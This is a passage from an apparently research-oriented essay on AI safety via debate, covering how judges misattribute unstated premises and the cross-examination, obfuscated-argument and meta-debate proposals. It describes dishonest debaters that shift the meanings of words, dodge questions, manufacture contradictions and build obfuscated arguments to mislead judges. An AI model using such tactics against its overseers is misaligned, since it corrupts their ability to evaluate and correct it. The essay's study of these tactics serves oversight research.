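1. The language model DeepSeek v3.2 receives a premise and a claim. It writes one, two or three short statements that lead from the premise to the claim.
2. A parser turns each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, and software translates the graph into a logical formula. "The boy does not want to go", for example, becomes *arg0(want, boy)* ∧ ¬(*arg1(want, go)* ∧ *arg0(go, boy)*), where *arg0* marks who acts, *arg1* marks what is wanted, ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".
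3. The software compares the parts of the claim with the parts of the premises. If two parts are similar enough in meaning, it treats them as the same. "A tiger is walking" and "a tiger is moving" score 0.85, which is above a threshold of 0.6, so they match. Another model looks for conflicts, such as a tiger that is both walking and sleeping.
4. A program called a SAT solver checks whether the premises could all be true while the claim is false. If they could not, the claim follows.

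Feng and Hunter used two existing collections, ARCT and ANLI. ARCT contains arguments with a missing premise. ANLI gives the beginning and end of a story and asks what happened in between. In one story, for example, a piano teacher spends the morning reading because none of her students had a lesson. Both supply a correct missing statement for each item. The table shows how often the method found that the claim followed, out of the 250 cases per setting in which it should have.

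| Added premises | ANLI | ARCT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6% | 27.6% |
| The collection's own statement | 52.0% | 29.2% |
| One step by the model | 62.4% | 48.0% |
| Two steps by the model | 66.0% | 49.6% |
| Three steps by the model | 71.6% | 56.0% |

The method found that the claim followed more often with the model's premises than with those supplied with the collections, which barely helped. This does not show that the model's premises were better, because the method's standard of entailment is loose. With nothing added, it already found that the claim followed in half of the ANLI cases. The percentages also cover only cases where the right answer was "yes", so a method that always returned "yes" would score 100%. Feng and Hunter ran a separate test that included unhelpful premises. When three model-written steps replaced the original statement, the F1 score for recognising entailment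 rose from 0.21 to 0.58 on ARCT and from 0.46 to 0.67 on ANLI. The improvement is therefore real, but the results are far from reliable.

The matching step probably explains some of it. When no sentence contains a negation, the claim follows only if each of its parts matches a part of some premise. Three sentences offer more parts to match than one, and a sentence that nearly repeats the claim matches best. Feng and Hunter told the model to avoid repeating the claim, but "Inspected bridges are safe to cross" would comply and still contain most of the defender's conclusion. The graphs also ignore tense, so "The bridge was safe" and "The bridge is safe" have the same graph, and the method could miss the gap that matters in the bridge argument.

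#### The August 2026 extension

In *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (August 2026), Feng and Hunter applied a similar method to whole arguments. An argument graph shows which statements in a text support or attack which others. They used 112 short texts that experts had already marked up this way. This time they told the language model whether the premise supported or attacked the claim, and the model wrote further premises to explain the connection. The software then had to classify each pair of statements as support, attack or neither, using only the text and the added premises.

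On 420 pairs, with equal numbers of each kind, guessing would be right about 33% of the time. The method got 42.6% right with no added premises and 51.2% with one, each at its best settings. With a chain of premises, it got 55.5% right at four steps and did slightly worse at five. Feng and Hunter had the model write six steps but always discarded the last because it often just repeated the claim.

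The model had the correct relation when it wrote the premises, so the accuracy partly measures whether the premises conveyed that relation. This is not a problem if the aim is to explain a connection that a debater has already asserted with "because". But pairs with no relation received no added premises. Without a comparison in which they did, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from good premises and how much from having more text to match.

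Both methods test whether a premise closes the gap in an argument, but not whether the writer relied on it. In an example from the August paper, a writer argues that landfills are bad for handling rubbish because they produce a lot of odour. When the model wrote a single premise, it supplied "Odor is a negative environmental impact." When it wrote a chain, it wrote that the odour indicates poor decomposition, which releases harmful gases, which pollute the air and damage people's health. The writer may have meant only that landfills stink. If a judge attributed the chain to the writer, an opponent could win by showing that the gases are harmless.

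To test whether writers relied on a supplied premise, researchers could ask them which of several premises they had in mind before showing them any evidence. They could also refute the supplied premise and see whether the writers give up the argument. A writer who keeps the argument might be stubborn, but if most writers keep it, the premise was probably the model's own.

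## How judges attribute the wrong premises

When a judge credits a debater with a premise it never relied on, the mistake usually helps one side. It helps the opponent if the premise is easy to refute, and the debater if the premise is better than anything in its own argument, since the judge has then given it a stronger case than it made. The judge may not notice the mistake in either case, because the argument reads smoothly with the premise added.

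Most research on this problem concerns human arguments. Recent experiments on AI debate and related methods recorded which answer judges chose, how confident they were or which debater they preferred, but not what the judges thought each debater had claimed. We can therefore only infer misattribution from these results, and the inference is uncertain because a judge may reach a bad verdict by misreading an argument or by understanding both arguments and weighing them badly.

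### A premise that is too strong

A judge may attribute to the defender the general rule that every bridge which passes an inspection is safe, even though the defender does not need it. The opponent can then win the point by mentioning one collapsed bridge elsewhere. Judges may be prone to this error because a general rule is short and makes the argument valid, while a more accurate premise needs qualifications such as "rarely" and "unless something has happened since".

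Oswald and Lewiński (2014), in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, define a straw man as the misrepresentation of someone's position in order to refute it easily, by methods such as misquotation, selective quotation and taking words out of context. Sally Jackson, whose 1996 work they discuss, suggested that fallacies may lie in "the interpretive and reconstructive choices of the hearer". On that view, a judge who writes down too strong a premise may commit a fallacy without wishing to refute anyone. Oswald and Lewiński object that this leaves out the speaker, who makes the fallacious move. A debate judge has to allow for the fault being either the speaker's or the hearer's. If the defender wrote "Inspected bridges are safe", the opponent can fairly refute it, but the defender shouldn't lose because of that premise if the judge wrote it.

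Lewiński and Oswald (2013) argue in *When and how do we deal with straw men* that whether a paraphrase is a misrepresentation depends on what kind of activity the speakers are engaged in. A loose paraphrase that nobody would mind in a family quarrel might be unacceptable in court. AI debate has no customs for this yet, so its designers would have to tell judges how closely a paraphrase must follow the original.

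*Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014) argues that some straw men are not fallacious. The others are fallacious partly because the speaker uses them to end the argument and to present the other side as not worth taking seriously. If an opponent asks "Do you mean that every inspected bridge is safe?", they may have misread the defender, but the defender can still correct the misreading. An opponent who instead writes "Inspected bridges collapse, so the defender has no case" is trying to end the discussion.

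### The opponent's paraphrase

A judge can also pick up a wrong premise from one debater's paraphrase of the other, an error that favours the debater who paraphrases. Suppose the defender writes, "The bridge is safe for ordinary traffic." Two turns later the opponent writes, "My opponent assures us that this bridge can carry anything", and points out that a 60-tonne crane would bring it down. The judge remembers the opponent's sentence, which is more recent and more vivid, and enters it in the defender's commitment store.

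Stevens (2021) notes in *Fooling the Victim* that a straw man need not contain anything fallacious by itself. The problem appears only when someone compares it with a more accurate account of the original position. A judge who doesn't go back to the defender's words is therefore unlikely to notice the straw man.

Oswald and Lewiński use psychology research to explain why listeners often don't check. Jackson thinks people accept what they are told unless something makes them doubtful, and stop checking when the effort seems greater than the issue is worth. Dan Sperber and colleagues argue that listeners monitor whether they can trust the speaker and whether the message is consistent. The opponent's paraphrase could pass both tests. The claim that the bridge can carry anything fits the evidence about the crane, and a judge who has found the opponent's other evidence reliable has no special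 reason to doubt the paraphrase.

In their 2013 article, Lewiński and Oswald add that a straw man deceives people only if they lack the information that would expose it. In a debate, the defender can supply that information if it has another turn.

#### Wording that makes a straw man acceptable

*What makes a straw man acceptable* (Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald, 2019) reports three experiments on how the wording of a straw man affects whether people accept it. In the first, participants found a straw man more acceptable when it attacked the speaker's argument than when it attacked his standpoint. In the bridge debate, the defender's standpoint is its answer, that the bridge is safe, and its argument is the inspection. If the finding carries over, an opponent could distort what the inspection is meant to prove more easily than the answer itself. This would be unfortunate, because the judge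 knows the answer from the start but often has to supply part of the argument.

In the third experiment, Schumann and colleagues found that participants considered a straw man more acceptable when it echoed the speaker's explicit meaning than when it echoed an implicit one. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that people are more suspicious of attacks on what a speaker only implied. But an opponent who stays close to the speaker's wording may find it easier to misrepresent the speaker without being caught.

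The other experiment concerned *puisque*, a French word for "since" that can signal that the speaker is repeating someone else's claim. In later work, Schumann and colleagues compared *puisque* with three similar French expressions and found that each had a different effect on how persuasive a straw man was. All these experiments tested how people responded to a straw man, and none required a judge to decide what a debater was committed to.

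#### Detective stories

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested whether misleading styles of argument can change human judges' verdicts. In each debate, two models argued about who committed the crime in a detective story, with one accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers prepared 68 debates from four stories. In 64 of the debates, one side used fallacies, jargon, extra length or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to stick to the first information they receive. The straw man was one of seven fallacies the models could use.

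Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect. Overall, the manipulations moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). That side was wrong in half the manipulated debates, so a shift in its favour is not a shift towards the truth. For fallacies alone the shift was 7.1 points, but the interval ran from −3.9 to 18.0, so the experiment does not show that fallacies had an effect, and it provides even less evidence about straw men.

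Two features of the design probably made the manipulations look more effective than they would be in a live debate. Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. They also left the other side's turns unchanged, so that side could not object when the manipulated side misrepresented its position.

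After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed a bias. The 88 who correctly identified the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Noticing the bias may have protected them, but people who had already rejected a side may also have been readier to call it biased.

Participants were right more often when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first (63% of the time) than when it spoke second (41%). Carro and colleagues found the opposite preference in their 2025 experiment with a model judge, which favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models when debaters took turns. The second speaker had the last word in both experiments, so the last word is not a reliable advantage. Letting a debater paraphrase its opponent in the final turn is still risky, because nobody can correct the paraphrase.

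### A premise that is too good

Suppose the defender says, "The bridge is safe because it has stood for ninety years." It may mean only that a bridge that hasn't fallen down yet won't fall down now. The judge thinks this argument is too weak to be what the defender meant, and supplies the premise that engineers have maintained the bridge throughout. The opponent then shows that old steel can crack after decades without visible trouble. The judge's error favours the defender, because this evidence would have refuted the defender's own argument but only weakens the judge's improved version.

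One reason judges attribute the wrong premises is that they habitually read arguments charitably. Good writing may be another cause, since judges tend to assume that clear, confident prose has equally good reasoning behind it. *Don't Feed The Trolls* discusses "iron manning" as a relative of the straw man. If judges improve arguments in this way, a debater can do better by leaving a gap for the judge to fill than by stating a premise that the opponent could attack.

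Telling judges to be more charitable, or less, won't solve the problem. Judges who always pick the most plausible premise will rarely create a straw man, but they will often repair bad arguments. Refusing to repair anything would instead lead them to hold debaters to crude premises the debaters would have rejected.

### The judge's own knowledge

When the defender says that the bridge "passed its inspection", the judge needs some idea of what an inspection involves. In one judge's country, inspectors park loaded lorries on a bridge and measure how far it bends, so she takes the defender to be claiming that this bridge passed such a test. Another judge believes that inspectors just look at a bridge from the road, so she takes the defender to be claiming that a quick look is enough. The first mistake favours the defender and the second favours the opponent.

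Neither debater is likely to correct these mistakes, because neither knows what the judge has added. The judge may not know either. When Lucinda took Laszlo's remark about the garbage as a request, she did not notice that she was adding an assumption. The problem may be worse in AI debate than in ordinary conversation, because the judge knows less than the debaters and so is more likely to add a false premise.

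A judge can reasonably use her own knowledge to decide whether a claim is true. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people helped by a language model answered questions better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, those who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the advantage came from people giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusting the model. If so, a judge may often reach the right verdict without following the argument closely.

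The detective-story experiment may show this error. Among the participants who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. One possible explanation is that judges have to supply more premises of their own for an argument from motive, which depends heavily on what they think people are like, than for an argument from a footprint. But careful readers may have been more likely to notice the physical evidence, and Liu and colleagues did not test whether directing people's attention to it would help.

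### A reading that fits the judge's view

Suppose the defender writes, "There have been no serious problems since the inspection", and the opponent produces a photograph of a crack. A judge who crosses the bridge every morning takes "serious" to mean "likely to cause a collapse", so he sees no contradiction. A judge who has always distrusted the bridge takes it to include any structural damage, so he decides that the photograph contradicts the defender's claim. Each judge has chosen the reading that suits his existing view, and the error favours the debater he already agreed with.

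This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Recchia and colleagues looked for it in people checking a model's answers. In one study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, a model from 2023, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew that most, but not all, of the answers were right (the actual figure was 75%).

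After their research, the participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This happened even in a group that earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Half of all participants also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested researching, but the list did not help. They got 73% of the answers right, compared with 74% for those without it. Ten other people who saw no AI answers also got 73%.

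Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it. In the bridge debate, a judge might look up the inspection, find that the bridge passed, and feel surer that it is safe. But the judge has checked only the stated premise, not the claim that nothing has happened to the bridge since the inspection, which may never have been written down.

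In their other study, 192 people each answered four questions before and after talking to a language model. Half of them also read a model's arguments for both answers. That half moved less towards the model's answer than the rest, and were right more often when the model was wrong. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly. So seeing the other side may help people resist a wrong answer, but neither study was a full debate, and both measured only answers and confidence.

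#### Human and model judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether a debate can change a judge's mind. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic aircraft. In each experimental condition, roughly half of the judges began with a true general view of the subject and half with a false one, such as the belief that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Each judge chose between two more specific claims, read a debate about them between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters had three turns of up to 100 words each.

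The study had 507 participants, divided among several procedures. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among those who read a debate and judged it alone. It did not change significantly among those who questioned a single model arguing for one answer (from 51.3% to 48.8%).

Carro and colleagues also used weaker models as judges. They put a true or false general view into some models' instructions and gave others no view. The table shows some of the results.

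| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given a false view | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2, given a false view | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a false view | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.2, given no view | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B, given no view | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Two of the three models with a false view moved further from the truth after reading a debate in which one side argued for the truth. We would expect this from judges who interpret both sides to fit what they already think. But a model given a false view in its instructions may keep that view because it is following those instructions, whereas the people really held their views, so the comparison with people isn't quite fair. The comparison also can't show whether the models misunderstood the truthful debater or understood its argument and rejected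 it.

The last two rows are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 was right about 85% of the time before it read anything, so its accuracy after the debate is weak evidence of how well it read. Gemma, a much smaller model, became far less accurate after reading the debates, and we can't tell why from the verdicts alone.

Prior views may also have influenced the judge in Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment with moral dilemmas. When the two debaters wrote their arguments at the same time, the judge model gave the same verdict on a given question in 84.5% of its judgements on average, regardless of which models were debating or which argument came first. Carro and colleagues took this as a sign that the judge's own beliefs played a large part, though they acknowledge elsewhere that one side of a dilemma may be easier to defend.

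### Commitment mistaken for belief

A judge may correctly record that the defender is committed to the bridge being safe, and then mistake this commitment for the model's own opinion. Because the model knows a great deal about engineering, the judge counts that opinion as evidence in addition to the inspection. But if the defender was assigned its side, the model may not hold that opinion. This error favours whichever debater sounds more sincere.

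A judge may also make the opposite mistake, assuming that the defender is only playing a part and letting it abandon a false claim without penalty because it "never really believed it". This favours a debater that has been caught out. Both mistakes come naturally because in everyday life people who argue for something usually believe it, and we excuse people who are obviously speaking for someone else.

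In Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment, models won more often when they argued for what they appeared to believe, but another model preferred their arguments for the other side, rating them as offering more evidence and examples and attacking the opponent more. A judge who took energy and thoroughness as signs of conviction would therefore tend to attribute the opposite belief to the model.

Carro and colleagues propose telling human judges about these patterns so that they can give better training signals. It is unclear how judges should use this information, because they can't see which side a model believes and the two findings support different conclusions.

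### Good debaters and good readers

Capable models argue well, but this does not guarantee that they can follow an argument, so using one as the judge may not avoid the errors human judges make. De Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, had language models take part in debates and then tested their understanding of dialogue. The models kept up a coherent and persuasive debate but did poorly when asked about its structure and context. De Wynter and Yuan connect this to the weaknesses of models as evaluators.

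Robinson and colleagues found similar evidence when they compared persuasiveness with formal outcomes. The gap between the two was even wider for models that divided the work among several calls or looked up examples, which made them sound more convincing without a matching improvement in formal results. Zheng and colleagues found that models also agreed poorly with people about whether courtroom answers helped or hurt a witness.

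None of this shows that a model judge would supply worse premises than a person, because a reader can follow an argument without being able to describe its structure, and newer models may do better. But a designer should test how well a model attributes commitments before using it as a judge, however well it debates.

### How errors accumulate

Most arguments need several unstated premises. A full reconstruction of the inspection argument might contain these five:

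1. The inspectors examined the parts whose failure would bring the bridge down.
2. Inspectors rarely miss serious defects in those parts.
3. Nothing has seriously damaged the bridge since.
4. Traffic is no heavier now than the inspectors allowed for.
5. The remaining risk is low enough for the bridge to count as safe.

Suppose an argument has five premises, the judge has a 90% chance of attributing each one correctly, and the errors are independent. The chance that the whole reconstruction is right is 0.9^5, or about 59%, so about two in five reconstructions contain at least one wrong premise. The table gives the same calculation for other cases.

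| Chance of getting each premise right | Three premises | Five premises | Ten premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

Some errors don't change the verdict, such as slightly misstating the premise about traffic when nobody disputes it. But the opponent chooses which premise to attack and will look for the weakest. If the judge gets four premises right and exaggerates the fifth, the opponent will probably attack the fifth.

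The errors are also unlikely to be independent. If the judge is right about each premise 90% of the time, the chance of getting all five right could range from 50%, if no two errors occur together, to 90%, if they always do. A judge's prior view would tend to make them occur together. Someone who already distrusts the bridge may read all five premises in their strongest and least defensible form. Such a judge will produce more error-free reconstructions than if the errors were independent, but the bad ones will contain several errors, all helping the same debater.

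An early mistake can also cause later ones. Suppose the opponent wrongly paraphrases the defender as saying that inspected bridges are always safe, and the judge records this. The defender later remarks that the old bridge upstream is dangerous, although it also passed inspection. The judge now sees a contradiction where there is none and decides that the defender is careless. When the defender next writes something ambiguous, the judge picks the worse reading. If the defender then protests that it was only talking about one bridge, the judge may take this for a retreat. To undo the mistake, the judge now has to correct the original entry and also withdraw the contradiction, the low opinion of the defender and the readings based on that opinion.

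## Checking an attribution by questioning the debater and hearing the opponent

The obvious way to find out what a debater meant is to ask it, and its answer could also correct a misleading paraphrase by its opponent. But a debater in a zero-sum game will give whichever answer helps it most, and by the time someone asks, it has usually seen where its opponent is attacking. A team at OpenAI ran into this problem in 2019 in debates between people.

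### One claim with two meanings

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates in which two people argued over a puzzle from the book *Thinking Physics* before a judge who found the physics confusing. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

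In the early debates, the dishonest debater often dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak part of its argument, so the team split each debate into rounds. Each new round dealt with one disputed claim from the round before, and the judge decided the whole debate mainly on the last round. Debaters had 250 characters for each argument.

This narrowed the debate, but it gave the dishonest debater another way to avoid refutation. The debater could claim both X and that X implies Y, where X had two meanings. X was true in one sense but implied Y only in the other, in which it was false.

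In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it floats in a tub of water. A debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so the water spills over.

Suppose the ice weighs 90 kg. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, so the iceberg displaces 90 litres, ignoring the tiny weight of the air. Of this, 70 litres is ice and 20 litres is the part of the bubble below the waterline. When the air escapes, the ice sinks until 90 litres of ice are under water. The ice now displaces 20 litres more than before, but the total has not changed, so the water level stays the same.

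| What "the iceberg" means | "Its displacement increases" | "If its displacement increases, the water spills over" |
|---|---|---|
| Ice and air together | False (90 litres before and after) | True |
| Ice alone | True (from 70 to 90 litres) | False |

The argument works only if both claims are true in the same sense, which they never are. When the honest debater objects that the displacement stays the same, the dishonest one says it was talking about the ice, and when the objection is that the water need not spill over, the dishonest one says it was talking about the whole iceberg. A judge who concentrates on the final round sees only a sensible defence of whichever claim the honest debater has just challenged.

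The honest debater can try to explain the switch, but the explanation is hard to fit into 250 characters and hard for the judge to follow. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations did not work reliably. The judge also could not rule against whoever was ambiguous, because honest debaters were ambiguous too at that length.

A debater arguing that a bridge can carry lorries could change the meaning of "inspection" in the same way. It claims that the bridge passed a full inspection and that any bridge that passes one can carry lorries. When the opponent asks for proof of the first claim, the debater uses "full inspection" to mean a look at every part of the bridge. When the opponent attacks the second, the debater uses it to mean a test with loaded lorries, which nobody carried out.

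### Questioning a saved copy

Asking for clarification works if the opponent asks before choosing which claim to attack and a short answer settles the meaning. Otherwise the debater can fit its answer to the attack, or avoid answering. In one early debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to know what "the density varying" meant and asked a question of its own.

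In an interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety, Barnes said she first thought of having debaters write down, before the debate began, every claim they might need. She gave this up because nobody could write down an answer to every possible challenge, especially with an opponent looking for omissions. Her team's solution, called cross-examination, relies on saving a copy of the model, which a designer can't do with a person.

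1. The opponent picks an earlier claim, objection or answer and writes a question about it of at most 200 characters.
2. A copy of the debater, saved just after the debater wrote that text, answers in at most 200 characters. The copy doesn't know what happened later in the debate.
3. The opponent can ask the question several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge.
4. The question and the chosen answer go into the transcript in place of an argument by the opponent.

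The questioning takes place outside the main debate, so the judge spends no time on exchanges that nobody quotes.

Suppose the honest debater asks a copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. The copy can't tell which answer will be convenient. If it says only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilled water. If it says both, the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases. If the copies answer at random, the honest debater can show the judge two contradictory answers, because ten copies choosing between the two meanings by coin toss would all agree only about 0.2% of the time.

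Barnes and colleagues also give an example with prime numbers. The dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. The debate narrows to its claim that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four, and then to its claim that two primes lie "between 5 and 10". If the range includes 5, the claim is true, since 5 and 7 are both prime, but the debater has counted 5 twice because it is also one of the primes up to 5. If the range excludes 5, the debater hasn't counted anything twice, but 7 is the only prime in the range. The honest debater asks what "between" means, and the answer is "greater than 5 and at most 10". The claim is now plainly false, and the judge can check it.

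Barnes told Filan that under this rule a statement means whatever the debater would have said it meant just after writing it. The judge therefore does not need to know whether the model had any particular meaning in mind. The judge attributes to the debater the meaning its copy gives, even if the copy had not considered the matter until someone asked.

The opponent could use the same method to find an unstated premise. If it asks a saved copy of the defender the question about a ship striking the bridge, the copy has to answer before the opponent reveals any evidence of a collision, so the defender cannot adjust its argument to fit that evidence.

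Since nobody can copy a person, Barnes and colleagues devised two substitutes for human debates. In one, if an answer surprises the opponent, the debaters go back to the original statement, settle its meaning and replay the debate from there. This depends on good faith, because a losing debater could keep going back indefinitely. In the other, each debater has a teammate who sees the debate only up to the disputed statement. The questioned debater and their teammate answer separately, and the opponent's teammate wins the debate for their side by correctly guessing which answer came from the person with less information. The team had not tested this version, and a reader pointed out that a debater who expects to lose should always call for a guess, since a random guess is right half the time.

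Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination looked promising in several practical examples. The debaters were people, though, and the examples don't measure how much saved copies help.

### The theoretical gain

In the original proposal, Irving and colleagues showed that a judge with polynomial time can reward correct answers to any problem in PSPACE, provided both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size *n* (for example, as *n*² rather than 2^*n*). Cross-examination extends this result to NEXP, a larger class that includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

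The reason is the iceberg problem on a larger scale. Imagine a computation with 2^*n* steps, where the contents of memory at any one step are too long for the judge to read. The dishonest debater describes the memory at the start, middle and end, and the final state is wrong, so at least one half of the computation must contain an error. But the description of the middle is vague, so it may have one reading that fits the first half and another that fits the second. The honest debater then can't tell which half to attack.

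With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater, saved at the start, for any single digit of the computation's memory at any step. If the copies usually give the same answer, the dishonest debater has in effect committed to the entire computation, and the honest debater can narrow the dispute to one false step. If the dishonest debater later changes a digit to hide the error, the honest debater can question the early copy several times and quote the answers that contradict the change.

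The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In *Debate update* (December 2020), Barnes and Christiano called the hope they had based on the proof "overly optimistic". If debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, the guarantee shrinks to a class called MA, roughly the problems whose answers have a proof short enough for a debater to write out and give to a checker. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) also notes the early assumption that the AI can solve the hardest problems in PSPACE, and argues that research on scalable oversight should start from what a model can learn.

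A reader of the December post suggested a simpler method, in which each debater would first write out its whole argument in language the judge can understand, and its opponent could then quote any passage. This would fix the debater's commitments without saved copies, but only for arguments short enough to write out. Many practical questions may well have arguments that short.

### Manufactured contradictions

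A dishonest debater can also use cross-examination against an honest one. Suppose an honest model gives a stray answer 5% of the time, perhaps because it misreads the question. If its answers are independent, the chance of at least one stray answer in ten is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The opponent can then quote that answer beside something else the model said. The table gives this chance for other cases, also assuming independence. The last column is for an opponent who asks about five statements ten times each.

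| Rate of stray answers | One question | Ten questions | Fifty questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 99% |

A single stray answer could lose a debater the debate, because under the OpenAI rules judges were to assume that at least one debater never lies.

The simplest remedy is to show the judge all the answers. The judge can then treat a debater as inconsistent only when at least three of its ten answers differ from the rest. Under this rule, an honest model that gives a stray answer 5% of the time will be wrongly judged inconsistent about 1% of the time, while a debater that chooses between two meanings at random will be caught about 89% of the time. When the answers mostly agree, the judge can take the most common one as the commitment.

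This remedy is less effective when the errors are not independent. A confusing question may mislead several copies at once, and the opponent has a reason to write confusing questions. One reader of the OpenAI report worried that even honest copies would disagree on very obscure questions, such as whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. It would help to let the questioned debater reword the question and ask its own copies.

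Someone also has to decide whether two answers differ. Another reader gave the example of one copy saying "dog" and another saying "canine", a difference that matters in some debates and not in others. So although cross-examination gives the judge better evidence for an attribution, the judge still has to interpret it.

### Evasion and unstable incentives

When asked whether a claim is true, a copy might refuse to choose, saying that the question is badly framed and the claim is neither true nor false. Barnes and colleagues reply that the debater then can't use the claim later, because the opponent can quote the refusal. This works well when the debater has to state the claim, but less well for unstated premises. The bridge's defender, for example, never needs to say that nothing has damaged the bridge since the inspection. If the defender's copy won't answer a question about damage, the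 judge should stop supplying that premise for the defender.

But some questions do frame the matter wrongly. The copy is right to refuse to answer "Why did the council hide the crack?" if there was no crack. Barnes and colleagues suggest that the opponent reword the question to meet the copy's objection, and quote the refusals if they continue. They still think some mixture of evasion and inconsistency might defeat the method.

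Cross-examination also gives the dishonest debater conflicting incentives during training. Both debaters are copies of the same model, and the dishonest one does best if its opponent can't predict its answers. But its own saved copies must all give the same answers, or the opponent will quote the inconsistency. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another, teammates lose unless they make the same move, and teammates can't communicate in secret. The researchers suspected that the debating game had no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change. If so, training might keep cycling between strategies and never settle on honesty.

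### Errors that nobody can find

Cross-examination can make a debater's commitments clear without making the false one easier to find. Barnes discovered this when she played both sides of a debate about whether water would squirt equally far from two pipes. She was confident that it would, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also argue for the wrong answer using Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but she couldn't say where the mistake was.

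Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument is large and has few errors, and neither debater knows where they are. In their construction, the dishonest debater argues for a false claim F by picking a claim A that seems about 50% likely to be true, then claiming that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. The dishonest debater can defend each claim by splitting it again in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and only one is false, so an opponent who picks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

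Cross-examination doesn't help here, because the dishonest debater keeps its meaning fixed, and its copies can give the same answers every time. The honest debater can only say that there must be an error somewhere, and a dishonest debater could say the same about a long, correct argument. In both cases, the judge sees a complicated argument in which almost every step that anyone checks is right.

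How often this would happen is uncertain. Barnes told Filan that the team had not firmly established the problem by experiment. They had written some such arguments and judged by eye that people could learn to produce them. Models may be better or worse than people at writing these arguments and at finding the errors in them.

Later theoretical work has made some progress. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presents a form of debate in which one debater, the prover, breaks the problem into smaller claims. It handles obfuscated arguments but excludes some correct arguments whose conclusions are too sensitive to the probabilities given to the smaller claims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers another protocol with stronger worst-case guarantees. These are mathematical results, and their assumptions may not fit the errors in an ordinary argument about a bridge.

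### True claims that mislead together

Sometimes a debater's claims are all true and unambiguous but together give a false impression. The bridge's defender might write, "The bridge passed its inspection last year. The council has spent two million pounds on it since. The new work finished on schedule." If the council spent the money on decorative lighting, all three claims can be true and still be very little evidence that the bridge is safe. The suggestion that the council strengthened the bridge is a conversational implicature, so the defender can deny meaning it when challenged.

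In a debate that narrows to one disputed claim, the opponent has nothing to attack. Asking what each sentence means wouldn't help either, because the meanings are not in doubt. Barnes and Christiano therefore add to every round the question of which answer is better, given the claims the debaters have made in that round. They call this meta-debate. The opponent can choose this question for the next round and argue that spending money on lights doesn't make a bridge safe.

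Meta-debate makes explicit a commitment that the defender could otherwise leave vague. The defender offered the three facts as support for its answer, which committed it to the claim that they are good support. It must now defend that claim or lose the round. The judge doesn't have to prove that the defender meant to suggest any structural repairs.

The weakness is that the judge has to consider several claims together, which narrowing the debate was meant to avoid. An opponent with no good objection to any single claim could also keep returning to the general question. Barnes and Christiano proposed a remedy for a similar tactic, in which a debater repeatedly steers the debate back to the same question. Debaters give up a small part of their score to choose what the next round is about. An honest debater can win those points back by exposing an error, while a debater with no error to expose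 loses them.

### When judges ask the questions

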